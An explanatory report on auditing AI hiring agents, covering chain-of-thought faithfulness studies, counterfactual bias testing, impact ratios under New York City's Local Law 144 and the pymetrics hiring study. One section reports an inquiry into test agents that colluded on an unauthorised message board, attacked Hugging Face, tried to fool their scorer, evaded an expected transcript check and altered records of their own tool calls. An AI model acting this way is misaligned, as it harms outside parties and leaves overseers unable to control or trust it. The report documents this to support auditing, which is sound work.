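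The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For a hiring agent, the Act requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and does not mention instructions, retrieved documents or written reasoning.

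A vendor might therefore log only that version 4.2 produced a ranking at 14:02 and argue that this is enough. An auditor could reply that nobody can trace a ranking without the searches behind it, but the text doesn't settle the dispute. Six months is also short, since a rejected applicant may take longer to learn that an agent was involved. So an auditor should specify in the contract what the traces must contain, rather than rely on the legal minimum.

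### Whether reading the trace audits the logic

Reading an agent's full trace counts as auditing its logic, as a vendor may claim, only if three conditions are met. The trace must contain everything the agent read, wrote and did. The reasons written in it must be the ones that produced the decision, with no important cause left out. And a competent reader must be able to recognise a bad reason in the text.

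Traces are often incomplete because many model companies give customers only a summary of the chain of thought, or only the final answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports an experiment on 12 open-weight models that searched for keywords showing that a model had noticed a hint planted in the question. These keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognised, though a simpler explanation is that answers are short and the models weren't asked to list what influenced them. Either way, an auditor who sees only the explanation sent to the recruiter misses much of the evidence.

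The most tested premise is that the written reasons are the real ones. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a user's opinion or data that appeared to come from the grading system. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so length is not evidence of faithfulness. When the researchers used reinforcement learning in a way that increased models' use of hints, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This matters for agents because developers often train them with reinforcement learning.

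Both models date from early 2025, and newer results vary widely. Young used the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Models acknowledged a user's suggested answer 53.9% of the time, but hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. An auditor therefore can't take a faithfulness rate from one published test and apply it to another model or another influence.

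Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions that contain no hints. One sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and supports it with different reasoning each time.

Most of these experiments put the hint in the user's message, whereas an agent gets much of its information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared the two. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested subjects, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's own views. The evidence came either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, with identical wording. It was either a plain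 summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the view. The researchers then measured how often answers followed the user's view, and how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. They combined the two as

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the view × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision).

If half the answers follow the view and 40% of those record the decision, the rate of silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. In all 15 models, silent adoption was more common when the view arrived through a tool than when it was in the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the view than when they read a summary. Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between the two channels in seven models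 and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption of views stated in the user's message increased.

The hiring agent's note that a recruiter prefers candidates without employment gaps would reach the model in the same way, as the result of a memory lookup. The experiment tested deference to a user's opinions, not treatment of applicants, and another language model did the scoring, so the exact rates may not carry over. But the effect was in the same direction in every model, so an auditor has good reason to trust written explanations least where an agent relies most on its tools.

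*Biases in the Blind Spot* is closer to a hiring audit. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model look at a few applications and suggest features that might sway a decision. For each feature, they made two versions of every application, one with the feature and one without, and asked the model under test to decide on both. They counted a feature as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions more than chance would explain and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

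The statistical test depends only on those flipped pairs. The hiring task had 1,336 pairings of a CV with a job description. Suppose changing the applicant's sex flips 140 decisions, 90 in favour of women and 50 in favour of men. The difference is 40 in 1,336, or three percentage points. If sex made no difference, the flips should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would arise by chance about once in a thousand tests. With 300 pairings and the same rates, the split would be about 20 to 11, and one that uneven would arise by chance about once in seven tests. An auditor who tests many features must set a stricter threshold for each, because some will look significant by chance. For 30 features, the researchers' method would require a probability below one in 600 instead of one in 20.

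The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. In hiring, five of the seven favoured female applicants without citing sex, and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans without citing race. The effects were about three to five percentage points. The researchers caution that details of the applications might explain the direction of these effects, and the hiring task used only one job description, for a software engineer. They also tested the method on a model they had instructed to be biased, and it detected 85% of the biases the model had been told to conceal. The method can find only biases that a person or model has proposed for testing, and the auditor still has to judge whether a bias is unfair.

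One of their loan cases shows why a careful reader can miss such a bias. The researchers added a sentence about religion to an application and left the finances unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so an auditor would notice the problem only by comparing the two. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

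Having a language model read the transcripts doesn't reliably solve this problem. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts from eight of their models and judge how far each answer was tailored to the user. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5. Giving it the chain of thought as well as the answer raised the AUC by at most 0.02 when the user's view was in the message, and had no detectable effect when the view came through a tool. An auditor who reads traces will still catch openly stated bad reasons, such as an agent writing that a candidate is too old. But the absence of bad reasons in a trace is weak evidence that none influenced the decision.

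### When the agent has to write its reasoning down

Some researchers think these experiments set too strict a standard. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) in reply to the early results. METR accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But it compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, which a model uses to remember intermediate results and to plan. If a task is too hard for the model to do without the scratchpad, the essential steps have to appear there, even if the scratchpad isn't a full account of the model's thinking.

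A model can copy a hinted answer or slightly favour one kind of name without writing anything down, but it is much less able to plan fifty steps without writing them out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites work showing that reasoning can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* objects that necessary reasoning can still be incomplete. For example, an agent might need to write out a comparison of twelve candidates and still not mention that one candidate's name decided a close call.

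This dispute is partly about words. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since a chain of thought can omit a hint and still be accurate about the steps it includes. It also finds that models mention hints more often when they can reason at greater length. The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete matters less in a fairness audit, where the omitted cause may be the one that the law forbids. Even the sceptical *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuing to use chains of thought for monitoring, provided that auditors verify them before treating them as explanations.

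An auditor can test whether an agent's decision depended on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. Researchers have done this by cutting the reasoning short, or inserting a mistake, and letting the model finish. If the hiring agent writes that a candidate's certificate has expired, the auditor can replace "expired" with "valid" and see whether the ranking changes. If it doesn't, the ranking probably didn't depend on that sentence. Results vary considerably from task to task, so the auditor has to run the test on the agent's own task.

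The hiring agent's written reasoning should therefore be fairly good evidence of how it planned its search, but poor evidence of small preferences between similar candidates. Counterfactual tests are a better way to detect those preferences.

### A counterfactual test on the hiring agent

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an applicant's sex affects the agent's shortlist of ten. The auditor copies the candidate database, picks the CV of Daniel Price and makes a second version for Danielle Price. The pronouns and email address must change too, because a leftover "he" would contradict the new name and could affect the result. The auditor keeps all the other candidates the same, because each candidate's rank depends on the others. The auditor also clears the agent's memory before each run so that nothing carries over from the last one.

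For a classifier, the auditor would now compare two scores. But the agent takes several steps, and the name can affect each of them. In Daniel's run, the agent might search for the projects listed on the CV and find two that succeeded. In Danielle's run, it might search for an explanation of an eight-month gap that both CVs contain, and find a post about returning to work after having a child. The agent then writes in its traces that Daniel has a strong delivery record and that Danielle's recent experience is uncertain. Each comment fits the evidence found in that run. By the ranking step, the two runs differ in much more than the name, so the auditor can't tell whether the model responded at that step to the name or to the different evidence.

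Chance also complicates the test, because the agent may search differently on two runs of the same CV. If Daniel makes the shortlist in 13 of 20 runs and Danielle in 9 of 20, the gap is 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 30. With 200 runs each and the same rates, the margin falls to about 10 points, well below the gap. Because the agent searches freely in these runs, they measure the whole effect of the name, including the effect of any searches it prompted, which is what an applicant would experience.

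To find out where the effect arises, the auditor can replay fixed tool results. The auditor saves what the tools returned in one of Daniel's runs, changes the name wherever it appears, and gives the same results to the model with each version of the CV. The auditor then does the same with results from one of Danielle's runs. Invented figures for 200 runs in each combination might look like this:

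| | Tool results from Daniel's run | Tool results from Danielle's run |
|---|---|---|
| CV in Daniel's name | shortlisted in 65% | shortlisted in 50% |
| CV in Danielle's name | shortlisted in 60% | shortlisted in 45% |

Changing the tool results moves the rate by 15 points whichever name is on the CV, while changing the name alone moves it by five. Five points is within the margin of error, so the auditor would need several hundred more runs to know whether the name matters at the ranking step. Most of the difference comes from what the agent found, so the auditor would next test whether it reliably looks into career gaps more often for women. Removing names before the ranking step would do little about that, so the vendor would have to remove them before the agent chose its searches, or make it run the same searches for everyone.

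Replay tests how a model continues after a tool result, not which tool it would choose. Gema and colleagues note this limitation in their own experiment, where they wrote the tool call and its result into the transcript themselves. An auditor who used only replay would therefore miss the main fault in this example. A frozen copy of the database is a useful compromise, since the agent chooses its own searches but the same search always returns the same result.

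These runs all use one CV. They may explain what happened to that applicant, but to describe the agent's general behaviour, the auditor has to repeat the test across many CVs and jobs. If the budget allows only 200 pairs of runs, testing 200 different CVs will reveal more about the agent than testing one CV 200 times.

### The inquiry into the agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of agents' hacking skills, when about 1,200 of the agents began communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,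 reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call this the only external investigation of the incident. Because it applied no pass mark, it was an inquiry rather than an audit, but it is an unusually detailed attempt by outsiders to establish agents' reasons.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. The main evidence was a copy of the message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full chains of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

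The investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By comparing these with the message board, they estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for use of the board. To test its coverage, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. Any auditor with two separate records of the same events can check coverage this way. The investigators learned only from the larger set that some agents had altered the record of their own tool calls, which happened in about 7% of transcripts.

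To infer motive, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, label the reasons that each of the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour wrote down. An agent could have several labels. The model labeled 97 transcripts as showing interest in the program that scored the test, 89 as showing interest in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as showing a wish to help other agents. It labeled the scoring program as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators say they had no time to inspect these labels carefully.

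Their conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, rather than steal answers, is better supported than the percentages. The agents' stated reasons, messages and actions all agree with it. Many of the agents had already worked out that their tasks were impossible as set, so a stolen answer would have been of little use to them. Before the attack, the largest projects on the board were attempts to fool the scorer. Some agents even gave up their own chance of passing to gather information about the scorer for the others.

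The written reasoning also showed that the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and check how they had reached their answers. They spent much of their effort evading this check, which, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built. The investigators could hardly have found this mistake from the agents' actions alone, which supports the view that written reasoning is informative when a task requires long planning.

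The investigators also concluded that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents expressed ethical doubts in their transcripts, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried. Such a search depends on what agents write, so it would miss any motive they acted on without mentioning.

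About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated. The investigators could not query this model, so they could not test the agents' stated reasons by experiment on it. For instance, they could not rerun an agent with a solvable task, or hide the other agents' messages, to see whether it would still join in. Their account of motive is based on reading what the agents wrote, supported by patterns in behaviour.

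GPT-5.6 Sol agents did much of that reading and produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which the three investigators could only spot-check. The investigators caught the model missing data and inventing differences between datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but say they might have missed them.

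OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents in training and a later intrusion into its own systems. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, so the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. One cut they note concerns how the main model was trained and used. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

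METR had called in July for inquiries into serious incidents to examine the agents' motives and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreed questions covered the motives but not how training produced them. The inquiry can therefore explain why the agents thought the attack would help them, but not why they were so determined to pass the test.

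## How bias in an agent's decisions is measured

To find out how a hiring agent treats women, or people over 55, in general, an auditor has to sort the results for many applicants by group and decide how large a difference matters. Knowing why the agent rejected one applicant isn't enough. "Bias" can mean unequal outcomes, unequal error rates or unlawful discrimination, and an agent can show any of these without the others.

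An auditor can measure bias as a difference in outcomes or in error rates between groups. If an agent shortlists 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women, the auditor can find the difference in outcomes by counting. Error rates can be measured only by finding out which applicants were suitable. The auditor might then find that the agent wrongly rejected 10% of suitable men and 25% of suitable women.

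Discrimination is a legal conclusion. US law forbids employers to treat applicants worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. It can also forbid a practice that unintentionally disadvantages a group, known as disparate impact. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that a gap in selection rates may be enough to start an investigation but doesn't necessarily make the employer's conduct illegal. Its legality can depend largely on whether a less discriminatory procedure would have served the same business need. They add that a 2025 executive order put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny, with unclear consequences for US policy.

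An auditor needs to run counterfactual tests and also compare outcomes, because each method can miss bias that the other detects. The hiring agent might pass a counterfactual test by treating identical CVs the same whatever the name, yet shortlist fewer women because it marks down career gaps and more women have them. Comparing outcomes would miss a preference for men's names if the agent still shortlisted equal shares of men and women, which could happen if the women who applied were better qualified.

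### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For the women above, it is 21% ÷ 30%, or 0.70. Under the "four-fifths rule", a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a ratio below 0.8 deserves scrutiny.

A low ratio can also arise by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues, following the EEOC's guidance, count a gap as adverse impact only if it is statistically significant too. If the two groups have selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂ and sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together, the test statistic is

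*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

A *z* of at least 1.96 would arise less than one time in twenty if the agent treated the groups alike. With 100 men and 100 women, rates of 30% and 21% give a *z* of about 1.5, so the auditor can't rule out chance. With 1,000 of each, the same rates give a *z* of about 4.6.

The impact ratio depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If an agent approves 95% of one group's refund requests and 85% of another's, the ratio of approval rates is 0.89, which is above the four-fifths threshold, but the agent refuses the second group three times as often. When an agent approves nearly all requests, an auditor should report both comparisons.

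### Why fairness measures conflict

Equal selection rates are one definition of fairness. A second is equal error rates, where the agent wrongly rejects the same share of suitable people and wrongly accepts the same share of unsuitable people in each group. A third is calibration, where people with the same score are equally likely to be suitable, whatever their group. If the agent gives only a yes-or-no shortlist, the auditor can at least check whether the same share of shortlisted people in each group is suitable.

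These measures conflict when groups have different base rates (shares of suitable people). Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B are suitable. In group A, the agent shortlists 40 of the suitable people and 10 of the unsuitable ones. The table shows what happens to group B when the vendor tries to equalise each measure in turn.

| | Suitable people rejected | Unsuitable people shortlisted | Suitable share of shortlist | Impact ratio |
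|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Group B, with equal error rates | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) | 0.64 |
| Group B, with equally reliable shortlists | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0.40 |
| Group B, with equal selection rates | 0 of 20 (0%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 1.00 |

No better choice of candidates would remove the conflict, because the odds that a shortlisted person is suitable equal

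the odds in the group as a whole × (share of suitable people shortlisted ÷ share of unsuitable people shortlisted).

When error rates are equal, the bracket is the same for both groups, here 80% ÷ 20%, or 4. In group A, the odds that a person is suitable start at 1 to 1 and become 4 to 1 after shortlisting, which is 80%. In group B, they start at 1 to 4 and become 1 to 1, which is 50%. The shortlists can be equally reliable only if the groups start with the same odds or the agent never shortlists an unsuitable person. Even an agent that made no mistakes would shortlist 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, giving an impact ratio of 0.40.

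People who audit the same system can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. ProPublica judged COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, by its false positive rate, which is the share of people who didn't reoffend that the program had labelled high-risk. Vadlamani and colleagues recount that this rate differed by race, and that the developer replied that the program was calibrated across groups. They report that a later auditing tool confirmed both claims. The auditor and auditee have to agree on the measure before testing begins, or the auditee can pick one that it passes.

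In hiring, the impact ratio is easier to calculate than error rates because it requires only counts of applicants and selections in each group. Calculating error rates requires knowing which rejected applicants would have done the job well, which can't be observed because they weren't hired. An auditor could have independent recruiters judge a sample of rejected applicants, but if those recruiters undervalue women, an agent with the same bias will appear to make few errors. The impact ratio doesn't depend on such judgments, but it also doesn't account for whether applicants were suitable.

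### What New York City requires

The impact ratio is the core measure in the bias audits that New York City requires under *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021). An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's effects, describes the law as the world's first mandate to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

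The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. The scoring rate is a poor measure for an agent that ranks candidates and forwards the top ten. Half the men and half the women might score above the median, giving a perfect impact ratio of 1.00, even though the top ten are all men.

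The auditor must use historical data, meaning records from actual use of the tool, unless there is too little for a statistically significant audit. In that case the auditor may use test data, such as invented CVs, and must explain how it was obtained. Several employers may pool their records. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before.

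An auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the vendor or the employer or have a material financial interest in either. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, keeps no list of approved auditors, according to its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

The city's rules set no pass mark. In one of their worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median compared with 75% of Hispanic men, an impact ratio of 0.33. According to DCWP's guidance, the law doesn't require an employer to act on such a result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The example includes only 12 Asian women. In another, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women, based on 7 selected out of 17. Selecting one more would have raised the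 ratio to about 0.90. Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but they must explain why and still publish the group's numbers.

Local Law 144's categories omit age and disability, so an agent could reject every applicant over 50 without the audit showing any bias. Derek Mobley, a Black jobseeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability after he was rejected for more than 100 positions at companies that use its software. Of these three grounds, an audit under Local Law 144 would produce figures only on race. According to *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), the judge has ruled that federal anti-discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do.

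The most serious omission from an audit of a hiring agent may be the search for candidates. Under DCWP's guidance, the audit duty doesn't cover scanning a bank of CVs, approaching potential candidates or inviting applications, because the people involved haven't yet applied for a specific job. Suppose the agent's search finds 10% of the men in a database and 7% of the women, and the agent then shortlists half of the applicants of each sex. If the men and women it finds apply at the same rate, an audit that starts with applications will find that the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 1.00, whereas the ratio is 0.70 when measured from the database.

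Employers can also decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer could say that its recruiters treat the agent's ranking as one consideration among several. If an employer has published no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it has broken the law or concluded that it is exempt. Bommasani and colleagues, citing earlier research, call this "null compliance".

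### How the city has enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The law firm DLA Piper summarises them in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

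Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Their firm sells such audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. They also explain that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. The figure of 17 in 32 therefore measures shortfalls among companies that tried to comply and doesn't cover companies that published no audit.

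DCWP relied on complaints to find the others, but it received only two during the review, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). One reason may be that complaints didn't reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, operators misrouted 75% of the calls. Timko and Schmidt write that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Applicants also can't complain about a missing audit unless they know that a tool screened them and that it should have been audited.

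The department's commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), had told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that when the law passed. Fines are modest, at up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, though each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

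DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor the annual deadlines and seek technical help from another city office. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, and it didn't commit to investigating all the potential cases the Comptroller had found. DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had received two complaints and seldom looked for violations, so it would have little such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

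The audit duty seems not to have changed in 2026. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page lists no amendment to the rule. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and does not change private employers' duties. Hoodline also reports a bill that would create an AI office with its own complaint portal.

DCWP, the agency that enforces the law, has changed more than the law itself. It has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency also has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers,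 NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

### How a tool can pass overall and fail for particular jobs

The calculation has a weakness that better enforcement would not fix. DCWP lets employers pool records even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of job, and a pooled ratio can hide large gaps. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers behind *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, gave Dunham the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs.

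A model might screen 1,000 applicants from each of two groups for warehouse jobs, and the same number for finance jobs. If it selects 50% of the first group for each kind of job, and 60% of the second group for warehouse jobs but 38% for finance jobs, its overall selection rates are 50% and 49%, a ratio of 0.98. For finance jobs alone the ratio is 0.76, and the second group's higher selection rate for warehouse jobs does not help its finance applicants.

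Bommasani, Bana and colleagues looked for this pattern in records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. They obtained 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research. Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the results of at least 50 people already in the role from those of random people in its database. The classifier scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the classifiers didn't recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers treat these as rejections because employers with thousands of applicants were unlikely to consider them further.

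The results look acceptable overall. The classifiers recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio among these groups is therefore 0.90.

The researchers then calculated the ratio for each position with enough applicants of known race, and adjusted for the number of tests so that no more than about 5% of flagged positions would be false alarms. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. Without the adjustment, the shares would be 17.6% and 8.5%. The affected positions were popular, receiving 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants.

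These percentages include many applicants who succeeded, so they are not shares of people rejected because of their race. If the classifiers had recommended every group at the same rate as the most selected one, they would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants, out of about 40,000 to the affected positions, and 29,320 more from Asian applicants, out of about 115,000. These shortfalls are a better guide to the size of the effect. They occurred even though the games don't ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

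The evidence that a pooled ratio can conceal gaps is strong, because the researchers found such gaps in real decisions using a standard that pymetrics accepts. It is less clear how widely the finding applies, because the study covers a single vendor, whose games may behave differently from a CV screener, and the classifiers were not agents. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers expect they undercounted adverse impact, because the study excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race. They recommend that auditors calculate impact ratios for each position. This would apply equally to a hiring agent and would take little extra work if the employer kept the records.

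### Rejection of the same people by many employers

The pymetrics records also show how the same people fared with different employers, which an audit of one employer can't show. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If ten screeners each rejected 41.8% of people independently, only about one person in 6,000 would be rejected by all ten.

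That comparison is rough, because some positions reject far more people than others. Bommasani and colleagues made a fairer one by calculating how often people would be rejected everywhere if each position kept its actual rejection rate but decided independently. People were rejected everywhere more often than this, however many applications they made. The researchers ran the same comparison on an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce.

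This is partly because pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them, so a person who played badly once was assessed on the same result when applying to the next employer. In a few cases, two employers used exactly the same model.

The researchers also ran a simulation, scoring 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of the models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But when the researchers limited the simulation to positions related to those each person had actually applied for, people needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

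The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they can't tell whether the repeated rejections were unfair. Some people may have failed everywhere because they were poor candidates for the work they sought. The researchers acknowledge that this affects their finding on repeated rejection but not the one on adverse impact.

Hiring agents could produce the same pattern because most run on a few model families, although different instructions and chance variation between runs might reduce it. An impact ratio would not reveal it, because the people rejected everywhere may not share a race, sex or age. An auditor has to track individuals across employers to find them, and only a vendor is likely to have the records needed.

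### Measuring a process with several stages

Even within one job, the hiring agent makes several selections, and small gaps between groups accumulate. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups enter a process in which the agent searches, screens and ranks. At each stage it passes 50% of the first group and 45% of the second.

| | First group | Second group | Ratio at this stage | Ratio from the start |
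|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | | |
| After the search | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After screening | 250 | about 203 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| After ranking | 125 | about 91 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the process as a whole fails it. The overall ratio is the product of the stage ratios if the auditor calculates each stage's rate among the people who reached it. Three stages that only just passed, at 0.80 each, would give an overall ratio of 0.51.

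Conversely, if the search has a ratio of 0.70 and the vendor compensates by favouring women in the ranking, the overall ratio may look acceptable. The correction would help other women but not those the search missed. The auditor should therefore use the overall ratio to judge the effect on the group and the stage ratios to locate the cause. Both kinds of ratio require traces that record everyone who entered each stage, including candidates the search could have returned but didn't.

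Experiments on language models suggest that such gaps are realistic, but they don't show how much an agent compounds them. Arcuschin and colleagues found hiring biases of three to five percentage points in models that made a single decision on each application. Gema and colleagues used tool results but didn't test how models treat applicants.

If a model passed 50% of one group and 46% of another at each of three stages, the ratio of the second group's pass rate to the first's would be 0.92 per stage and 0.78 overall. The overall ratio for a real agent could be higher or lower, because a later stage may correct an earlier one, or the agent may write an unfavourable note about a candidate at the first stage and rely on it at the next two. An auditor therefore has to run the whole agent, since the result can't be inferred from a test of the model alone.

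### How many people a test needs

An auditor who finds no significant gap may simply have tested too few people. To compare selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The auditor needs about 385 people per group if the rates are 50% and 40%, and about 1,560 if they are 50% and 45%, as at each stage above.

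Many employers will never have that many applicants from a small group for one job. An average position in the pymetrics data had about 2,400 applications, of which fewer than 90 came from people recorded as Black and about 340 from people recorded as White. With those numbers, a true gap of 50% against 40% would give a significant result only about four times in ten. Position-by-position ratios reveal problems that pooled ratios hide, but a position with no significant gap may still be unfair. An auditor can partly make up for the small numbers by pooling only similar jobs, such as all junior accounting posts.

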